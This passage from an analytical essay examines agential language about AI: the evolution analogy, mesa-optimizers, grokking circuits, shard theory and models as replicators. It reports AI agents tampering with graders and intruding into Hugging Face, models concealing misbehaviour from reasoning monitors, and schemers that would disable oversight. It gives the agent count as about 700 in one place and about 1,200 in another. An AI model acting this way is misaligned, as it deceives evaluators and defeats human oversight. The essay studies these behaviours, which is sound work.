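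Their conclusion is still right, and it doesn't depend on the biology. "It predicts the next token" describes a model's output and its early training, but not how the model produces that output. To predict the last word of a detective story, a model might have to keep track of who was where at the time of the murder. The phrase also doesn't show that a model is harmless. Brennan and colleagues describe a 2026 intrusion into the computer systems of the company Hugging Face in which about 700 AI agents took part, presumably writing their commands one token at a time.

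### Evolution's "goal" and ours

People also use evolution as a warning about AI. In the usual version of the argument, evolution wanted us to reproduce but gave us brains that care about other things, and now we use contraception. Likewise, if we train an AI to want what we want, it may end up caring about something else.

The 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, an influential source for this argument, is more careful. They distinguish what a system is *optimized to do* from what it *optimizes for*. A bottle cap is optimized to keep water in a bottle because somebody searched through possible designs for one that would, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. They call a system an *optimizer* only if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it.

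Gradient descent is an optimizer in this sense, and it might produce a network that is also an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word for "below", and its objective may differ from the error measure used in training. They illustrate this with evolution. Plants carry out responses that selection has favoured, but humans also search through possible plans, and few people choose plans for their effect on allele frequencies.

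Hubinger and colleagues chose their wording carefully, replacing an earlier term, "optimization daemons", partly because of its anthropomorphic connotations. In a footnote, they call the comparison with evolution "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. Even so, they describe gradient descent as a process "with the goal of" creating a model for some task, though that goal belongs to the people who run it.

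The analogy reached a much wider public in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *IABIED Book Review* reports their argument that if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. The review that describes evolution as trying to give us children also says that we became "unmoored from that core directive" as we got smarter. The word "directive" implies that evolution gave us an order, which we then stopped following. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who criticize such arguments in *unfalsifiable stories of doom*, say that the book comes closer than anything else to a canonical case for AI doom.

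### Objections to the analogy

Critics disagree about whether humans have failed by evolution's standard. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that they have not, because human intelligence enormously increased our numbers. It adds that if intelligent species usually lost interest in reproducing, we would expect to find traces of extinct ones, such as ruined cities built by early relatives of the elephant.

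This argument relies on the wrong measure, since an allele can gain copies while losing share to its rivals, as the neglect allele did. The size of the human population therefore doesn't show whether "evolution" got what it wanted or was disappointed. To judge that, someone must first decide whether to count people, copies or shares.

A contributor to the discussion *are humans misaligned with evolution* objects that allele frequency is a property of genes, so it isn't surprising that people don't try to maximise it. Human genes have replicated a great many times without people needing to aim for that. This is correct, and it makes the story seem less paradoxical. But it doesn't answer Hubinger and colleagues, whose argument requires only that selection on one measure can produce creatures that aim at something else.

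The writer peralice collects several other objections in *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026). Peralice replaces evolution's "goal" with a loss function and argues that it would count inheritance by new individuals, with exceptions such as transposable elements. The function could not count DNA molecules, since an animal would gain nothing by packing extra copies of its genome into every cell.

So far this agrees with Williams and Dawkins. But peralice also claims that people are fairly well "aligned" with the spread of their genes, because most want a future that contains many people like themselves. That does not follow, because someone who works for the survival of humanity helps the carriers of rival alleles just as much, and so does not raise the share of their own alleles.

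The essay's best objection is that selection changes the genes that influence how a brain develops, and the brain then learns from its surroundings, whereas training directly sets the parameters of the finished network. The human case might therefore show that we would fail if we chose only a network's general design and left the rest to chance, which, as the essay points out, nobody proposes to do.

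In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) concludes that humans' sudden progress had causes specific to evolution. Animals take billions of learning steps during their lives, but what a generation learns is lost when it dies, and selection only slightly changes the balance of inherited traits. AI training does not start again from nothing after every small improvement. If so, human progress gives little reason to expect a "sharp left turn" in AI, a feared moment when an AI's abilities leap ahead and its good behaviour fails to keep up.

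These objections greatly reduce what we can infer from evolution about how likely unintended aims are. They do not refute the existence proof, and peralice accepts that a process which selects by some criterion can produce things with other goals. One reader of the essay replied that evolution is only one piece of evidence for a more general claim, that we cannot tell from a low training error how a system achieves it or what the system will do in new conditions.

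### The argument without evolution

The maze with red doors supports this general claim without mentioning evolution. If training ended with *a* and *b* both at 1, the program gives the same score to a blue door and a red vase in a new maze. If training ended at 2.5 and −0.5, the door scores higher. If *a* had started at 0 and *b* at 3, training would have ended at −0.5 and 2.5, and the vase would score higher. None of the three versions made errors in training.

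Barzdukas and colleagues produced a similar failure in real language models. They trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, on equal numbers of answers from two invented characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. The questions were otherwise identical. They then rewarded the model for correct answers to questions labelled A. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on these questions but fell from 40% to zero on those labelled B, because it now nearly always answered as Alice. When they rewarded correct answers to questions labelled B instead, the model came to answer mostly as Bob.

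The researchers had built both characters into the model, so the experiment does not show how often such failures occur on their own. But it is better evidence about language models than the human use of contraception, and we can describe it without attributing wishes to the training process. Reward made one pattern of answers more probable, and that pattern included refusals that the reward did not apply to.

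The claim that a network might search for outcomes of its own can also be restated without agential language, because Hubinger and colleagues define such a search by what happens inside the network. A surprising answer is therefore not enough to show that a network is searching. The program that scores a red vase above a blue door only adds two numbers, so it has not rejected its makers' goal in favour of its own.

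Talk of betrayal or rebellion does depend on describing natural selection or gradient descent as an agent. If evolution gave no orders, people who use contraception are not rebelling against it, and their example cannot show that an AI would turn against anyone. An AI could still be dangerous if it pursued an aim that conflicted with ours, depending on what the aim was and what the AI could do.

Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that everyone will die does not depend on describing evolution or gradient descent as wanting anything. But it needs much more support than the evolution analogy can give. Human evolution shows that a selection process can produce creatures whose aims differ from what it selected for. This one case cannot show that gradient descent would almost always do the same, or that the resulting aims would be fatal to us.

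## Circuits, learned drives and copied models described as agents

Gradient descent has no aims, but a network it produces might have some. Researchers also use agential language about parts of networks and whole families of models. They write that circuits compete, that learned drives "want" reward and that models "try" to spread. Okasha would count all of this as type 1 agential thinking, which he considers often justified. Whether it is justified here depends on how much of each sentence's meaning remains after translation into non-agential terms.

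### Circuits that compete

A *circuit* is a set of connected parts of a trained network that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers often describe circuits as rivals when they study *grokking*, in which a network quickly gets all its training examples right but starts to get new ones right only much later.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the delay to two circuits. A memorising circuit stores the answer to each training example. A generalising circuit forms more slowly and computes the answers using a rule that also covers new examples. It is more *efficient*, meaning it can give equally confident answers with smaller parameters. Training often includes *weight decay*, a penalty on large parameters. Once both circuits exist, strengthening the generalising one and weakening the other reduces this penalty without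 adding errors.

They tested this reasoning in a simulation where gradient descent could change the strengths of two fixed lookup tables. The simulation reproduced the delay. When they made the generalising table less efficient, it never gained strength, and when they let both tables gain strength equally fast, the delay disappeared.

The account also led to new predictions. A memorising circuit has to store every extra example, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows, while a generalising circuit can stay as it is. Memorising should therefore be more efficient below some critical size. Varma and colleagues took a network that had already grokked and trained it further on a much smaller set. Its accuracy on new examples collapsed, which they called *ungrokking*. Near the critical size, a network's accuracy on new examples improved only partly, to 83%. "The generalising circuit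 wins" is therefore shorthand for a claim that holds only under certain conditions, which we can use to predict when that circuit will lose.

### Two paths to one answer

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A network has two paths with strengths *w*₁ and *w*₂, each the square of a trained parameter. It adds their outputs, and the correct total is 1, so the error is

(*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 1)².

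*w*₁ starts at 0.1 and *w*₂ at 0.01. Each step of gradient descent multiplies both parameters by the same factor. If we subtract 0.05 times the slope, the first factor is 1.178, which raises *w*₁ to 0.139 and *w*₂ to 0.0139. The strengths keep their ratio of 10 to 1 and end near 0.91 and 0.09.

On its own, the second path would have grown to 1. "The first path crowds out the second" can therefore be translated exactly as "the first path removes most of the error, and with it the slope that would have strengthened the second." But neither path copied anything, and the second path's share of the total was one eleventh at both the start and the end, whereas the neglect allele's share fell.

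To get the replacement that Varma and colleagues describe, we have to add a penalty. Suppose the first path memorises and needs larger parameters, so that training minimises

(*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 1)² + 0.01(2*w*₁ + *w*₂).

The total still passes 0.95 within about 15 steps. After that, the ratio of *w*₁ to *w*₂ falls by about 0.2% per step, so the second path needs roughly 1,150 steps to catch up and another 1,150 to become ten times as strong as the first. The training error hardly changes for nearly all of this time. If the steps are small, the two shares now follow the replicator equation from the previous section, with the penalties as negative payoffs. Biologists use that equation for replicators, but here it describes paths that nobody has copied.

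*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) applies the efficiency account to networks that learn facts. Given that Ann's mother is Beth and Beth's mother is Carol, a network might infer that Carol is Ann's grandmother. If there are 1,000 basic facts and 10,000 inferred ones, a memorising circuit has to store all 11,000. A generalising circuit combines the basic facts and has to store at most 2,000 items, because each of the two steps may need its own copy of the basic facts.

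The same paper explains a failure by saying that the model "does not have any incentive" to store certain basic facts in its upper layers, where the second step takes place. These facts never served as a second step in training, so storing them there would not have reduced the error on any training example, and gradient descent did not produce that change. An incentive normally requires someone who can foresee a benefit, but this literal explanation involves no foresight.

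### Recent work on the delay

Later research has changed the picture of two rivals. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, trained 20 networks to combine the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects. Every network had memorised its examples by step 390, but the median network needed 64,050 steps to reach 95% accuracy on new combinations.

Before training, they calculated that the networks' representations of the rearrangements would have to end up in a 16-dimensional part of a 120-dimensional space. When they confined the representations to this part from the start, the median time fell to 150 steps. They also calculated the highest accuracy a network could reach without it. For example, a network that can detect only whether a rearrangement takes an even or an odd number of swaps cannot tell apart the 60 rearrangements of each kind, so on average it can be right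 at most one time in 60.

In networks where Jeong and colleagues did not intervene, the representations moved towards the right part of the space long before accuracy rose. The memorising contribution to the answers shrank as the generalising one grew. This is consistent with one circuit replacing another, but Jeong and colleagues describe the delay as a search.

"Search" is agential language too. They translate it as an increase, from about 0.133, in the fraction of the representations' squared size that lies in the right part of the space. A formula that they fitted to networks with a head start predicted a median of 63,158 steps for networks without one, an error of 1.4%. Hubinger and colleagues would not call these networks optimizers on this evidence, since a representation can move towards one part of the space without the network comparing that part with others.

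The confined networks generalised without weight decay, so a network does not always need a penalty on large parameters to generalise. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) also cites work in which grokking occurred without weight decay, and concludes that nobody has yet proposed a unified explanation. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a competition between two timescales, one for memorising and one for generalising, which few readers will take literally.

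The word "compete" can also hide how circuits help each other. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) studies networks that first learn to use the examples in their prompt and later rely more on what their parameters store. The paper uses "coopetition" to mean a mixture of competition and cooperation. When the researchers changed the data so that examples in the prompt matched the one in the question, the earlier strategy persisted. Biologists similarly found that "cheats" were useful to the bacterial mat.

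### Drives that want reward

A *learned drive* is a lasting tendency, acquired in training, to favour certain outcomes. Shard theory is the best-known account of such drives in AI safety. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises the version that Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed for people. When someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or to tell a joke. Similar thoughts then become more likely in similar situations, and the resulting influence on decisions is called a *shard*.

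In an Alignment Forum article, Udell and Noosphere89 extend the idea to artificial networks. They define shards as computations that steer behaviour in certain contexts. When a shard leads to reinforcement, the reinforcement strengthens the circuits behind that shard, which makes it more likely to activate on similar inputs.

Under this definition, "the friendship shard wants company" means that a computation makes actions that lead to company more likely in some situations. A shard resembles a selfish gene in that its effects help to preserve it, but reinforcement strengthens the shard in place rather than copying it. A network with several shards may also lack unity of purpose.

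In 2022 Turner used similar reasoning to argue that trained systems do not generally aim at reward. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and those may have been about something else. Turner proposed thinking of reward as a "cognition-updater", because the word "reward" suggests something anyone would want. His complaint is close to Midgley's about "selfish", but although he drew on the evolution analogy, he did not discuss the dispute over selfish genes.

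The two paths show how Turner could be right. Suppose a warehouse robot receives a reward for each parcel it delivers. Let *w*₁ be its tendency to deliver parcels because it recognises parcels and doors, and *w*₂ its tendency to deliver them because it predicts a reward. Both tendencies produce the same deliveries. If training strengthens both by the same proportion, as in the first version of the example, a tendency that starts ten times stronger than the other stays ten times stronger.

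But the argument depends on the assumption that a model's tendency to act for the sake of reward starts small. That may not be true of a language model, which learns from a great deal of text about reward before anyone trains it with reward. Turner later accepted this and now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022.

*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports a stronger objection from the writer gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. Part of this disagreement is about whether the target belongs to the learning algorithm or to the network it trains. Some programs calculate how much reward each possible action would bring and choose the action with the most, so it is fairly literal to say that they aim at reward. Other methods use reward only to adjust a network, which can then run without receiving any. People designed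 such a method to raise the average reward, but we can't infer from this what the network represents.

### Patterns that get themselves selected

In 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a *behavioral selection model* for predicting an AI's motives. Its main question, as restated in *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, is which kinds of "cognitive pattern" would act during training in ways that cause their own selection. A selected pattern still influences the AI's behavior after release. The post gives three prominent answers.

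| Pattern | What it aims at | What it might do after release |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Being selected, or something close to it such as reward | Find new ways to obtain reward |
| Schemer | A long-term goal, with selection as a means to power | Disable human oversight |
| Kludge | A collection of things that went with selection in training | Keep pursuing those things |

All three would behave alike in training. For instance, each would special-case a program's tests if doing so earned a high score. They differ only later, when new options appear.

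Only the kludge resembles the care allele. No biologist would ask whether that allele promotes guarding for its own sake or as a means to more copies of itself, but the question makes sense for a learned pattern, and people's safety may depend on the answer.

This makes the phrase "seeks selection" ambiguous. It can mean that a pattern has effects that lead to its selection, which is true of all three, or that the pattern represents selection and acts to bring it about, which is true of the first two. Inferring the second from the first is the mistake Midgley warned about, although in AI training the conclusion is sometimes true.

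The post's translation is a diagram of causes and effects. It draws its comparisons from human motives, such as the desire for status or children, and does not mention selfish genes. The post also acknowledges that its model omits reflection, which might be the main source of an AI's motives, and says that cultural processes will probably shape those motives too.

### Models as replicators

Ordinary training does not copy circuits or drives one by one, but the file that stores a whole model is literally a replicator in Dawkins's sense. Several papers from 2026 consider whether copied models could also evolve.

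Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that exact copying produces no new differences for selection to act on. Hintze therefore made tiny language models that reproduce through a text, a 1,791-byte program that trains a new model. The new model learns to write out the program when it receives the prompt "Let there be life!", and its version trains the next model.

Hintze sampled 20 texts from one model in each of three generations, and 14, 15 and 14 of them were exact copies. All the others contained errors that broke the program. He then added comments, which the program ignores. In one text "ever" became "evs.", and all 20 of that mutant's offspring inherited the error.

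In Hull's terms, the text is the replicator and the trained model is an interactor. How well the model memorises the text affects how accurately it passes the text on. Dawkins listed accurate copying among the properties of a successful replicator, but copying without any errors would stop a model's descendants from adapting. Selection tends to lower the error rate, and Hintze argues that a language model, unlike any organism, could lower its own rate to zero.

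Exact copies can still become more or less common. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of each of two models. A year later it runs 3,000 of the first and still 1,000 of the second. The first model's share has risen from 50% to 75%, though neither model has changed.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) considers a future in which AIs design their own successors. A successor may have little in common with its designer, so AIs can reproduce without copying themselves. Harris defines an AI's fitness as the amount of computing power humans choose to give its successors. Without further assumptions, fitness can fall from one generation to the next and even approach zero. But Harris proves that fitness converges to the highest level the AIs can reach if it has an upper limit and every AI has at least some minimum chance of producing a locked copy of itself.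 Copying therefore has much of the importance in this model that Dawkins thought it had in biology.

Harris also shows how deception could spread. In an example with invented numbers, one AI gets 5 units of computing power by being useful, while another gets 4 by being useful and 2 by misleading its evaluators. The second gets more in total, whether or not it intends to mislead anyone. Harris considers it unhelpful to attribute intentions to the machines here, because a program's successors follow mechanically from the program and the computer that runs it. He cites *The Selfish Gene* among works on the mathematical theory of evolution.

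In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulates models that inherit sets of "beliefs". Each belief has one number for how much it helps on a test of good behaviour and another for how much good it really does. Models with higher test scores leave more descendants. A belief is "deceptive" if it helps on the test but does harm. In one version of the simulation, 10% of the available beliefs came from a deceptive group, and by the end about 32% of the beliefs in the population were deceptive.

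Eicher's definition translates "deceptive" completely, but the word does badly on the test that came out of the argument about "charm", because "selection favours deceptive beliefs" makes sense in the everyday meaning and readers have no reason to look for another. By Eicher's definition, a bathroom scale that reads two kilos too low could be deceptive if customers liked it for that reason.

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) treat lineages of related models as the things that reproduce. A lineage grows when people deploy its models or use them to train others. It varies through training, and it competes with other lineages for computing power, money and attention. Lo and Zhao say that none of this requires an intention to reproduce.

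In Lo and Zhao's model, an AI that helps humans gives up resources it could have used to multiply. Helping can still spread if one failure can strike many copies at once and humans then restore the helpful ones first. They compare one of their conditions to Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of human rewards playing a role like relatedness. If humans rewarded all AIs equally, helpful ones would gain no advantage, just as an allele for helping gains none when its carriers help random members of a population.

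| | What descendants receive | Source of differences | What decides success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hintze | A text that trains the next model | Errors in writing the text | Whether offspring can reproduce |
| Harris | Whatever design the parent produces | The parent's designing | Computing power from humans |
| Eicher | A set of "beliefs" | Random replacement of beliefs | Score on a test |
| Lo and Zhao | A probability of helping humans | Training | Growth, including repair by humans |

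Only Hintze's experiments used real language models, and most of these were tiny. When he had one of the smallest ordinary pre-trained models available teach its offspring, a single generation took days of computing and passed on only part of the parent's knowledge. The other three papers work out what would follow from their assumptions. Finding out how closely real companies' choices resemble those assumptions would require studying the companies.

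### The selfish elephant

Dawkins accepted that a "selfish elephant" would need more explanation than a selfish gene, because elephants may well have selfish feelings. Circuits are like genes in this respect, since nobody thinks a circuit such as a lookup table has feelings. A whole model is more like the elephant, because it might represent a goal and choose actions that lead to it, which is a large part of what we ordinarily mean by "wanting" something. It could do this without feeling anything, so whether a model has goals is a separate question from whether it has feelings.

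The difference affects which explanations are good enough. Dawkins wrote of the large fish that spare their cleaners that the biologist calculates the future benefit and the fish does not. He added that the fish might calculate it as well, but "that is incidental". He was right about the fish, because the allele spreads either way. With an AI, whether it calculates may be the most important thing to find out. A model that calculates how to get a high score can look for a new method when the old one stops working or a more drastic one becomes available, which a model that has only learned some habits is much less likely to do.

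In the same article, Dawkins suggested that researchers had arguably taken behavioural definitions too far even for animals. He mentioned Donald Griffin's minority view that the bias against subjective language had become "an obsolete straitjacket", and allowed that biologists might one day accept this view.

### Mental terms for models

Researchers now have a similar argument about AI. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argued that the ape researchers had attributed human traits too freely, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory. They urged researchers on scheming to avoid the same mistakes. This is good advice about evidence, but it doesn't rule out that some models have goals.

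In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) go further and deny that language models are autonomous agents. They argue that an organism maintains itself by its own activity, while a language model is not directly affected by what it does. It also doesn't generate its own goals, and it is at most partly the source of its interactions with the world. They prefer to call it a "library-that-talks". They also criticize dismissing language models as mere statistics, because doing so leads people to overlook what the models can do.

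These may be the right criteria for autonomy, but an AI could be dangerous without meeting them. A guided missile does not choose its target or maintain itself, but it still corrects its course when the target moves. A model could likewise pursue a goal that came from training or a user.

The usual defence of mental terms is that they help us predict behaviour. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that this is obvious with people, since those who want children plan for them and those who crave status pursue titles and followers. But attributing a motive helps with prediction only if the motive is the right one. The table of fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges shows how hard it can be to tell which motive is right from behaviour in training.

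Lo and Zhao mention two pieces of behavioural evidence. One is a 2025 report by Bowen Baker and colleagues on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When training strongly penalised misbehaviour that was visible in the reasoning, the models concealed it and continued to misbehave. "Concealed" suggests an intention, but we can also say that the penalty made the models less likely to write about misbehaving without making them less likely to do it. This description predicts the same result, so the result alone cannot show that the models meant to hide anything.

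The other case is the intrusion at Hugging Face during an evaluation at OpenAI. The evaluation involved roughly 1,200 agents, and much of their activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. The intrusion is harder to describe without goals, because breaking into another company's systems usually takes many steps that make sense only as means to an end. The end itself is much less clear. An agent that wanted a high score might behave this way, and so might one that had learned to investigate graders because doing so had worked before.

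Evidence from inside a network could help separate these possibilities. Jeong and colleagues could test what their networks needed by supplying it or taking it away and checking whether the predicted change followed, rather than inferring it from accuracy alone. Researchers could test for a goal in the same way, by finding the part of the network that represents the goal and altering it. If the agent then found new and suitable means to the altered goal, "wanted" would be a fairly literal description. If it only lost one habit and otherwise behaved as before, "wanted" would be shorthand, as it is for the care allele. This test will be much harder to run on a large language model than on a small network with a task whose solution Jeong and colleagues could calculate in advance.
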